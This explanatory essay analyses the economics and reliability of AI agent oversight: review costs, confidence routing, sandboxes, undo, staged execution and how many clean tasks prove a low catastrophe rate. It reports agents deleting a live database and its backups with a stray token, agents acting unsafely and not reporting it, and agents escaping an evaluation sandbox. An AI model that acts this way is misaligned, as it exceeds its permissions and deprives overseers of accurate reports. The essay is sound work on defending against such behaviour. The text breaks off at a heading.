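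*Designing for Doubt* argues that company policy should define high-impact actions by the tools they use, instead of leaving the model to infer them from the wording of a request. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such a policy while the agent ran blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The system remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the agent had permission to act.

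The remaining loss also depends on what happens after the sorting step flags an action. If an automatic check catches 83% of harmful actions and blocks them, the remaining loss in the example is $13.60 a task. If it passes them to a user who refuses only 13.6%, the remaining loss is about $71. Anthropic's check usually makes the agent look for a safer route or ask the user directly. In this mode, users can't approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

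Even when people review only a few steps, they may still be needed in most tasks. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. They designed a rule that sends a step to a person if it is unfamiliar, unpredictable or high in value. The cost of handling a purchase is the cost of automating every step, plus the extra cost of a person for each step the rule sends on, plus a penalty for any automated mistakes. At one setting, 72.2% of steps needed no person, but only 49.6% of purchases went through without one. At a stricter setting, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. An agent working overnight stops if even one step needs approval and nobody is awake to give it.

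### Letting the agent's confidence decide

An agent's confidence could also determine which work a person reviews. *READY or Not* tested this with 16 AI systems that answered questions about patient records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system reported its confidence in each answer, and the answers with the lowest confidence went to a reviewer.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the answers right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Assuming, as the study did, that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases that nobody reviewed, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%. At $5 a review, using Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.4 would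 save 48 cents a case in review costs.

The exact size of the gap is partly an artifact of how the systems report confidence. With a reviewer, Sonnet 5 reached 85.6% and GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%, both well above the target, because the study required a safety margin and many answers shared the same confidence score. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different scores, so no cutoff worked and every case had to go to a person. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence predicted success, so a company can't use accuracy scores alone to choose the system that needs the least review.

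A standard measure of this ability, called AUROC, is the chance that a system gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, so their confidence was a weak predictor of failure.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found a similar pattern when models predicted their success before starting a task. On 1,140 programming tasks, every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers then offered the models a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models chose sensibly given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Several Claude Sonnet models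 and GPT-4.5 became more selective after seeing their failures, and earned much more as a result.

The models' self-assessments didn't generally improve over longer tasks. The researchers asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a coding task, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low may therefore ask too rarely near the end of a long task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the READY results suggest that newer ones still have limited ability to predict when they will fail.

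Confidence is a poor way to find irreversible mistakes. In the READY study, reviewing 30% of Sonnet 5's cases covered roughly 58% of its errors. If confidence identified harmful actions equally well, the agent in the table would still lose about $43 per task after review, compared with $16 if a person reviewed every irreversible action. Confidence might work less well for these actions, because an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy could still have high confidence when deleting it.

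### Using both expected loss and the probability of harm

The same uncertainty can call for different decisions depending on what is at stake. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a customer's address from 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it shouldn't send the item.

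Their system lets an action run only if it passes two limits, one on expected loss and one on the probability of serious harm. Both are needed because each limit blocks some actions that the other would allow. Suppose a company allows an expected loss of up to $10 per action, and a chance of up to one in 1,000 of losing more than $10. An email with a 2% chance of causing a $100 problem has an expected loss of $2, which is within the first limit, but it fails the limit on probability. A deletion with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a $1 million database passes the limit on probability, but fails the limit on expected loss because its expected loss is $100.

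An action that fails either limit needs a check or should not go ahead. A check is worth its cost only if it could change the decision. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, skipping it costs $20, and a reviewer charges $5 and judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the action is right or wrong. Based on expected loss alone, the agent should proceed without review if a mistake would cost less than $1,140, and ask the reviewer if it would cost between $1,140 and $5,440.

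If a mistake would cost more than that, the agent should neither act nor ask for approval, because with a reviewer this unreliable, an approved action would still be too risky to justify paying for the review. For the most dangerous actions, a company therefore needs either a much better reviewer or a way to make the action less risky.

The researchers tested their system in two simulated environments where some of the agent's memories were out of date. In the first, acting without checks caused harm in 67% of cases. With the system, none of the actions it assessed and approved caused harm, but it approved an action in only 44% of cases. About 7% of all runs still ended in harm, counting those where the agent had misunderstood the task or made a bad plan. In the second environment, harm fell from 19% to 8% of cases, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 35.5% to 28%.

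These decisions depend on someone entering accurate losses. In the example with the $5 reviewer, if a company recorded the loss from deleting its $1 million database as $1,000, the agent would go ahead without asking anyone.

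## Sandboxes, undo and delayed execution

When reviewers miss too many dangerous actions, a company can use containment, which means limiting what an agent's actions can damage or making them possible to undo. If the PocketOS agent had been limited to a copy of the database, or if its delete request had been delayed 48 hours, the same mistake would have taken a few minutes to fix.

Let q now be the share of tasks in which the agent takes a harmful action that would be irreversible without containment. Let s be the share of those actions that containment confines or undoes, and u the average cost of dealing with each one, such as the staff time for restoring a backup. (Both letters had other meanings in the earlier formula for q.) The average loss per harmful action, which was C, becomes

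s × u + (1 − s) × C

This effective loss replaces C in the break-even formula. The table applies it to the base example, with u at $100.

| Share confined or undone (s) | Effective loss | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | 5.25 in a million |
| 90% | $100,090 | 52 in a million |
| 99% | $10,099 | 520 in a million, or about 5 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,100 | 0.48% |
| 99.99% | $200 | 2.6% |
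| 100% | $100 | 5.25% |

When containment stops 99% of harmful actions, almost all of the effective loss comes from the one in 100 that gets through. An agent that takes a harmful action in one task in 1,000 would still need a reviewer, so containment has to be more reliable than 99%. Up to 99.9%, each additional nine of reliability raises the break-even rate roughly tenfold. Beyond that, the $100 repair cost makes up a growing share of the loss, so each further nine helps less.

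A measure can undo a mistake only if it covers that kind of action, someone notices the harm in time, and the restoration works. If each condition holds 99% of the time, s is only 97% and the break-even q falls to 176 in a million.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

A sandbox gives the agent its own copy of the files and blocks or restricts its network access. This raises s, because a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy, and keeps u low, because throwing away a damaged copy takes almost no effort.

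The main drawback of a sandbox is that it limits what the agent can do. An agent with no access to the email system can't send invoices, and one with no access to the live database can't correct a customer's address. The agent from the discussion of weak review has a catastrophe rate of 20 in a million and does tasks worth $20. With a reviewer who catches 80% of failures, it earns the company $10.80 a task. In a sandbox with s at 99%, its harmful actions cost only 20 cents a task, so without a reviewer it earns $18.80 on each task it can still do, before the cost of running the sandbox. The sandbox is the better choice unless it makes more than about 43% of the tasks impossible. The company could also use both, and pay for review only on tasks that need live access.

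Narrow permissions let the agent work on only part of a live system. They lower q by making some actions impossible, and they lower C by limiting the damage the others can do. Suppose the $1 million database holds records for 1,000 customers, and each task concerns one customer. If the agent's credentials cover only that customer's records, the worst deletion costs about $1,000, and the break-even q rises to about 0.5%.

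Someone has to set up these permissions for each kind of task, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs will stop or look for a workaround. Denied permissions were among the obstacles that led to unsafe behaviour in the experiments by Jha and colleagues. Narrow permissions also protect a company only to the extent that it controls every other credential the agent could find, such as the token that the PocketOS agent used.

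### Snapshots and version control

A snapshot records the state of a system so that someone can restore it later. Version control does the same for successive versions of files. Both raise s for mistakes inside the system they record, but they take time and storage.

The time required used to be a serious obstacle to saving the state before every action. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing methods with its own.

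| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Saves files | Saves running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (version control) | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Copying the whole directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker container, saved and restarted | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.1–0.7 s | No | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

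DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In the coding runs the researchers measured, one step changed about 0.005% of the files and 12% of the memory. DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the language model's next reply, so the agent loses no time.

Other systems add similarly short delays. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) cut the time to save a 3.6 GB shop database from 4.7 seconds to 0.08 seconds by copying only the parts that later change. Without this method, storage can become a bigger problem than delay. In *ToolSched* (2026), which schedules the work of agents that share a computer, each checkpoint added an average of 54 milliseconds to a command but took up about 600 MB. A task with 100 commands would fill about 60 GB if the system kept every checkpoint.

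*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a simpler system, which copied a 250 MB workspace and restored it after all 20 deliberate corruptions. The paper reports 14.5% overhead, but its own timings, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, give 39%. The extra 1.82 seconds still costs little compared with a $5 review.

The larger problem is that a restored system may differ from the original. Programmers often use Git to reverse an agent's edits, but Git ignores untracked files, which are those nobody has added to it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, restored a workspace with Git after 15 failed agent runs. A median of 73 differences remained, and none of the runs could continue correctly. Deleting the untracked files as well let 12 of them continue, but the other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' access settings. The researchers'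 own system, which had recorded the agent's changes separately from the start, restored all 15 in a median of about 4 milliseconds.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy work that other people have done since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with text files that a second person edited after the agent. Restoring the snapshot erased the second person's edit every time. Merging the versions preserved that edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved.

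*EvoUndo* (2026) tried to reverse one change that an agent had made to its own software while keeping a later one. This worked in 81% of 300 cases when the two changes affected different parts of the software, and in 44% when they affected the same part. A mistake therefore costs more to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. Restoring yesterday's backup of a busy shop's database loses a day of orders, so u is far more than $100.

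Undo can also reduce ordinary failures. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, with an automatic check that identified the first unmet requirement for the agent. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could return both its files and its memory to an earlier point while keeping notes on what had gone wrong. In a separate test on 50 failed runs, rewinding rescued 30% of them, while continuing without rewinding rescued 8%.

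In one task, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote files it was supposed to leave alone. Without rewinding, it tried to recreate the files and got their contents wrong. Starting from scratch restored the files but threw away the repairs it had already finished. Rewinding to just before the mistake restored the files and kept the repairs.

A partial undo may be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the agent's memory but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding. The agent acted as if its earlier changes had never happened, although they were still in the files.

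### Soft deletion, waiting periods and staged changes

Soft deletion hides an item and keeps it for a fixed time before erasing it. It raises s for deletions and requires only extra storage. It fails if the agent can also permanently erase the hidden items. A company that has to erase a customer's data on request still needs a way to delete it permanently.

A waiting period delays the action itself, so it also works for emails and payments, but it delays legitimate actions too. It helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. If a company notices 95% of wrong deletions within 48 hours and 99.9% within 30 days, extending the wait from two days to 30 cuts the effective loss from about $50,000 to $1,100.

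With staged changes, the agent works on a draft of the company's files, and messages to the outside world wait in a queue. Nothing takes effect until someone or something approves the result. Staging changes the catch rate as well as the loss, because someone who inspects the finished work can still stop a deletion that has only been made in the draft. For an agent with a catastrophe rate of 10 in a million, this raises the value of a $5 inspection from 80 cents a task to as much as $8.80.

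Cordon works this way, and automatically checks the whole task before anything takes effect. It checks the whole task because steps that look harmless on their own can do harm together. For example, an agent investigating an outage might leak a secret key by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log, and posting the summary to a chat channel.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. It stopped all 45 before they did harm, while the researchers' imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Waiting for approvals raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, and the success rate on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks didn't fall. But the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules were designed to catch. Even if real risks looked the same, 45 out of 45 would be consistent with a true success rate of 92%, and setting s to 92%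 raises the break-even q only to about 66 in a million.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter estimate from a larger test. The researchers built a system that holds back emails and other irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. They made 500 tasks fail in five ways, such as a tool error or a timeout, and counted the emails that were wrongly sent.

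| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sending first and compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix, with email correctly labelled | 0 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older ways of holding messages back also had no leaks once the researchers set them up for email. The 95% confidence interval for Atomix's leak rate runs up to 0.74%, so the test supports about two nines of containment, enough for a break-even q of about 700 in a million.

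Correct labelling matters as much as the mechanism. If 1% of harmful actions are mislabelled and 60% of those get out, as in the test, s can't exceed 99.4%, however well the system handles everything else.

Holding actions back also makes some tasks harder. An agent can't plan around the reply to an email that hasn't been sent. Atomix makes hotel and flight bookings immediately because later steps need the real confirmations, and it cancels the bookings if the task fails.

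### Refunds and other compensation

Cancelling a booking is a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without restoring the original situation. It therefore raises s but also raises u. In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, the airline refunds the flight, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nothing can cancel a confirmation email that has already gone out. If compensation always worked but cost an average of $10,000, the break-even q would be 525 in a million, about the same as for a 99% reliable undo that costs $100.

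Compensation also requires knowing what happened, which is difficult when a connection fails. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card, but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Simply trying again produced a duplicate payment, message or other effect in 53% of trials.

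A simple remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so that the receiving system carries it out only once. The labels cut duplicates on subscription renewals from 60% of trials to zero, and on wire transfers from 35% to zero. But only three of the 12 workflows had a receiving system that recognised the labels, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45%. Larger models might recover better than the ones in the main test, although commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

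Restoring an agent from a checkpoint creates a similar risk. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, a careless restore can repeat an action that has already taken effect or revive a permission that was supposed to expire. The survey also notes that researchers describe many such designs without measuring how well they recover from realistic faults.

### When task success starts to decide

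Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one task in 1,000. Without containment, these actions cost an average of $1,000 a task, and nobody would run the agent. With perfect containment, each harmful action costs $100 to undo, so the average is 10 cents a task, and a reviewer would save 8 cents of that. To justify its cost, a $5 review would also have to save $4.92 a task on ordinary failures, which happens only if the agent fails more than about 61% of its tasks.

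The switch happens only when s is close to 100%. With s at 99%, a reviewer would prevent $8.88 of losses per task, mostly from harmful actions, so the company should keep the review, and the catastrophe rate still determines the decision. At 99.5%, the reviewer would prevent $4.88, which is less than the $5 the review costs. Above about 99.9%, ordinary failures cost the company more than harmful actions do.

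Once review is unnecessary, task success matters mostly because it determines whether the agent is worth running. Suppose a correct result is worth $20, a wrong one is worth nothing, and computing costs $5 a task. With perfect containment, the agent stops being profitable when it fails about half its tasks. The company would therefore stop using the agent before failures became common enough to justify a reviewer.

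Containment also reverses which improvement in reliability is worth more. Raising this agent's task success from 90% to 99% is worth $2.70 a task, while making its harmful actions ten times rarer saves 9 cents. In the earlier example without containment, making irreversible actions ten times rarer was worth ten times as much as the same improvement in task failures. A company with good containment can reasonably choose the agent that finishes more work, even if it takes harmful actions somewhat more often.

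### What undo can't reach

All of this depends on s being high, but s is close to zero for some kinds of harm. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the person or program restoring it already has permission, and that nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

The last condition rules out disclosed secrets and sent messages. A company can replace a leaked password but can't make people forget a leaked medical record. Payments may be impossible to recover once they have settled and the recipient has moved the money. Physical harm is worse still, since restoring a snapshot can't heal someone injured by a delivery robot. Staging and waiting periods can prevent these harms, but only before the action takes effect. If a task ends with two such actions and the second fails after the first has succeeded, no queue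 on the company's side can reverse the first.

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too, as PocketOS found. The agent may need to read a backup to restore it, but it doesn't need permission to delete it, so a company can grant read access without delete access.

It is hard to say how much of an agent's work can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 115 (57%) of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. That is far above the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic found, partly because it counts a rarely used tool as much as a popular one. The 57% also includes tools whose effects are irreversible only in some uses. The labels are drafts, and when one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts. Most of the others were changed to say the effects were harder to undo, which suggests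 that a company shouldn't assume an action is reversible just because a tool's description mentions an undo command.

### Whether only prevention works

In the first chapter of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) present a theorem that no amount of review or undo can make up for a lack of prevention when a harm is irreversible. By prevention they mean making a class of actions impossible for the agent.

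The theorem concerns a limit on tail loss, meaning the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Let θ be the smallest loss from a catastrophe, p the probability of one in each session with a customer, and t the share of sessions that count as the worst. Without prevention, the tail loss is at least

θ × p/t

as long as p is smaller than t. In the paper's illustration, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions, and the limit applies to the worst 1%. Catastrophes then make up about 59% of the worst sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least $29,500. The company's limit is $2,500. Since neither review nor undo changes θ or p in this model, no amount of either can bring the loss within the limit.

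The proof is sound, but its result depends mostly on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption holds when reviewers inspect finished work, but not when they approve each action before it runs. In the paper's first simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they look at, including irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review can block the action, and describe the result as a claim about how a particular system is built.

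How much it weakens depends on the share of catastrophes that reviewers stop in advance. If that share is d, the minimum tail loss becomes (1 − d) × θ × p/t. The average catastrophe in the simulation costs far more than $50,000, and the tail loss without prevention is about $148,000. Reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of catastrophes to bring that below $2,500. People stopped 60% of overreaching actions in the most favourable experiment described earlier, and Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of dangerous commands. Those rates would reduce the tail loss to about $59,000 and $16,000 respectively. With these illustrative numbers, review alone would in practice fail to meet a $2,500 limit, but the automatic check would meet a $20,000 limit.

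The theorem also doesn't apply when catastrophes are rare enough. In the base example, where each one costs $1 million, an agent could cause 25 per million tasks before the average loss in the worst 1% of tasks reached $2,500. Irreversible harm makes prevention necessary only if it is also frequent or expensive enough to break the company's limit, and a company that only minimises expected loss has no such limit.

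Part of the disagreement is about the word "prevention". Nagaraj and Lee use it to include requiring an irreversible action to go through a separate process with its own authorisation, outside the agent's control. A payment that waits for a finance officer's signature would qualify, although most people would call that human review. The theorem shows less than its headline suggests. It shows only that measures that act after an irreversible harm can't stop it, so the harm has to be stopped beforehand, for example by a missing permission, a staged change or an attentive reviewer.

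Prevention also has to be highly reliable. The cheapest solution in the paper makes about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible, even though prevention costs more per unit than the other two measures.

### When the agent and its containment fail together

It is tempting to estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the agent's rate of harmful actions by the failure rate of its sandbox. This works only if the two are unrelated. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for a program that writes flawed code and a checker that misses the flaw, and it applies equally here. If b is the chance of a harmful action in a given situation and t is now the chance that containment fails in that situation, then

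average chance that both happen = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when harmful actions are more likely in situations where containment is weak. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one task in 1,000, and its sandbox has a hole in one task in 100. If the two are independent, the agent does lasting damage in 10 tasks per million. If a tenth of the harmful actions happen in tasks where the sandbox has a hole, it does so in 100 per million, and the expected loss rises from $10 to $100 a task.

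There are good reasons to expect harmful actions to be connected with failures of containment and recovery. The PocketOS agent left the staging environment using a token that also gave it a way to do harm. Nagaraj and Lee assume that in a deliberate attack, harmful actions become more frequent, recovery becomes less likely and the damage spreads further. In their simulation, this made the true expected loss about twice the product of the separate averages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), supposedly isolated agents got out of an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, so whether containment fails depends partly on how the agents inside it behave.

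The effective-loss formula allows for this if s is measured correctly, as a share of harmful actions. In the example above, a company that tested its sandbox on randomly chosen tasks would find that it holds 99% of the time, but the correct value of s is 90%. To find that value, the company would have to test the sandbox in the situations where its agent is most likely to do harm.

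## Measuring both rates, and how much testing a very low one needs

A few hundred tasks are enough to measure an agent's ordinary failure rate. If 40 out of 400 tasks go wrong, the 95% margin of error on the 10% rate is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about three percentage points either way. In the base example, the break-even catastrophe rate is 5.55 in a million if the true failure rate is 7%, and 4.95 in a million if it is 13%, so a more precise measurement would rarely change the decision.

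The same 400 tasks give almost no information about the catastrophe rate. An agent exactly at the break-even rate of 5.25 in a million would have a 99.8% chance of getting through all of them without an irreversible harmful action. An agent with a rate a hundred times higher would still have an 81% chance.

If the catastrophe rate is q, the chance of n tasks in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible after n clean tasks is the one that makes this chance 5%:

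(1 − q)^n = 0.05

For small q, taking logarithms gives n × q ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The 95% upper bound on q is therefore 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that q is below 5.25 in a million, a company needs about 570,000 tasks without a catastrophe. At 100,000 tasks a year, that takes almost six years.

An agent can be safe enough to work alone and still fail this test.

| True catastrophe rate | Chance of no catastrophe in 570,000 tasks |
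|---|---|
| 0.1 in a million | 94% |
| 1 in a million | 57% |
| 2.5 in a million | 24% |
| 4 in a million | 10% |
| 5.25 in a million | 5% |

The company would need about 900,000 tasks in total to show the same thing after one catastrophe, and 1.2 million after two. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a smaller example with a simulated robot, where showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

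The 95% standard is a convention, and a company that only wants to minimise expected loss can use its average estimate of q instead of an upper bound. If it starts by treating all values of q as equally likely, its average estimate after n clean tasks is 1/(n + 2), which falls to the break-even rate after about 190,000 tasks. The average estimate can be far below the upper bound. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that after ten clean runs the average estimate is 8.3% and the 95% upper bound is 25.9%.

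*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the standard of evidence from the stakes. Suppose deploying an unsafe model causes 100 times the loss of an unnecessary delay, the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, and a safe model does harm half as often as an unsafe one. The evaluator then needs 915 tests without harm if an unsafe model does harm in 1% of tests, and 92,097 if it does so in 0.01%. At a harm rate of 5.25 in a million, the evaluator would need about 1.75 million. Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 adds only 50% to the number of tests, while a tenfold lower harm rate requires ten times as many.

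### What counts as a clean task

An agent often builds up its record while people are still reviewing its work, which makes it look safer than it is. If reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions, 570,000 tasks without a loss show only that harmful actions get past review in fewer than 5.25 tasks per million, so the agent's own rate could be as high as 26 per million. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* identifies this problem in a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approvals in a row. A rejection resets the count, so the rule counts only actions that a person approved. The company can avoid the problem by counting each harmful action that a reviewer blocks as if it had happened.

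The company also has to notice the harm. In half of Jha and colleagues' runs with unsafe behaviour, the agent didn't report it. If the company discovers only half of its agent's irreversible mistakes, it needs twice as many clean tasks. Automatic monitoring helps, but if a monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, someone would have to investigate 570 false alarms over 570,000 tasks, compared with about three real catastrophes at the break-even rate.

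The rule of three also assumes that the tasks are independent samples of the agent's future work. Running the same 1,000 tasks 570 times each violates that assumption. If the agent tends to fail on particular tasks, the useful sample size is closer to 1,000, and the test could miss a dangerous kind of task that makes up 0.2% of the company's work.

### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers have already run into this limit. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed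 would take 114 years.

They allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in normal use but a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, and agents are easy to copy, so many copies can share the work. At ten minutes a task, 570,000 tasks would take one agent nearly 11 years, but 1,000 copies could finish in four days. If computing costs $5 a task, the whole test costs $2.85 million.

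Butler and Finelli's result therefore doesn't rule out measuring an agent's catastrophe rate, especially since 5.25 in a million is far less strict than one in a billion. The harder part is finding hundreds of thousands of realistic tasks and judging the results. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking whether an output is correct can take much longer than producing it.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what we can infer about a system's future from a long period without failure. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + x) chance of lasting another x hours, and so an even chance of lasting another t. If the same holds for tasks, an agent that has completed 570,000 tasks without a catastrophe has a 15% chance of causing one in the next 100,000.

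Other evidence, such as a developer's track record, helps only modestly. If a developer's last eight products all met their reliability targets, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next one will is 9/10. Combining such a record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement wasn't dramatic. To conclude after a short test that failures are extremely rare, an observer must already have believed it almost as strongly before the test.

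*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the exact form of the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Injuries are about 70 times more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test for those.

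Measuring a rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By the same formula, measuring an agent's catastrophe rate of 5.25 in a million to within 20% would require 96 catastrophes and 18 million tasks.

### How new models and tools weaken the record

A company that changes its agent can't assume the old count still applies. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a fix for a known fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. They thought the only way to be confident in a fix was to run the new version for a long time. Software that was reliable in one environment could also be much less reliable in another, and nobody knew how to calculate its failure rate in one from its failure rate in the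 other.

For an agent, a new model is a much bigger change than a bug fix. Princeton University's submission to NIST says that each update can change reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't show, and that newer models are not always more reliable. It recommends retesting agents at regular intervals. A new tool may also greatly change an agent's catastrophe rate, for example if it lets the agent delete records from a database it could previously only read.

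Suppose the company in the example changes models every three months. It runs 25,000 tasks between changes, so even a perfect record shows only that q is below 120 in a million, about 23 times the break-even rate. Results from earlier models still have some value if the models are similar. If the company counts each task done by earlier models as a tenth of a task done by the new one, 500,000 old tasks add 50,000 to the count and lower the bound to 40 in a million. However, there is no established way to choose that fraction.

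A model developer could collect 570,000 tasks much faster by combining records from all its customers. But the result would be an average over many different systems, and a company whose agent has access to unprotected backups could be at much greater risk than the average customer.

Rabanser and colleagues measure narrower kinds of behaviour rather than estimating a failure probability as reliability engineers usually do. They explain that such an estimate needs a definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. None of these is settled for agents, which may reach the right result by an unsafe route and may encounter tools or web pages that nobody anticipated.

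### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in simulated airline customer service, where it can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

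Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the request. They also became better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they didn't get better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

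Consistency between runs stayed low. If p is an agent's success rate over its five attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the study averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task is 80% accurate but scores only 0.36. One that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest is equally accurate and scores 1. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

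Rule violations became much less common in newer models, and severe ones were rare. The usual violation on τ-bench was a wrong amount in a refund or charge. These results are encouraging, but each model made only 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench. Even if a model caused no severe harm in any of them, its rate of severe harm could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. Because of this limit, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

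For the study's safety score, an AI judge, GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10. Errors rated 1.5 to 5.5 get a weight of 0.25, those up to 8 get 0.5, and those above 8, such as data loss, get 1. If the agent makes several errors in a task, only the worst counts. The score is

1 − share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations

The weights are much too close together to reflect financial losses. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.975, as one that commits high-severity violations in 2.5% of tasks. If a low-severity violation costs $10 and a high-severity one costs $1 million, the first agent loses $1 per task on average and the second loses $25,000.

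An example shows why the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Suppose an agent averages 0.80 on consistency, predictability and robustness, and does severe harm in 1% of tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Including safety as a fourth component would raise the average to about 0.85, so the agent would look more reliable even if it destroyed a database once in every 100 tasks. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a separate hard limit.

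### Whether the two rates improve together

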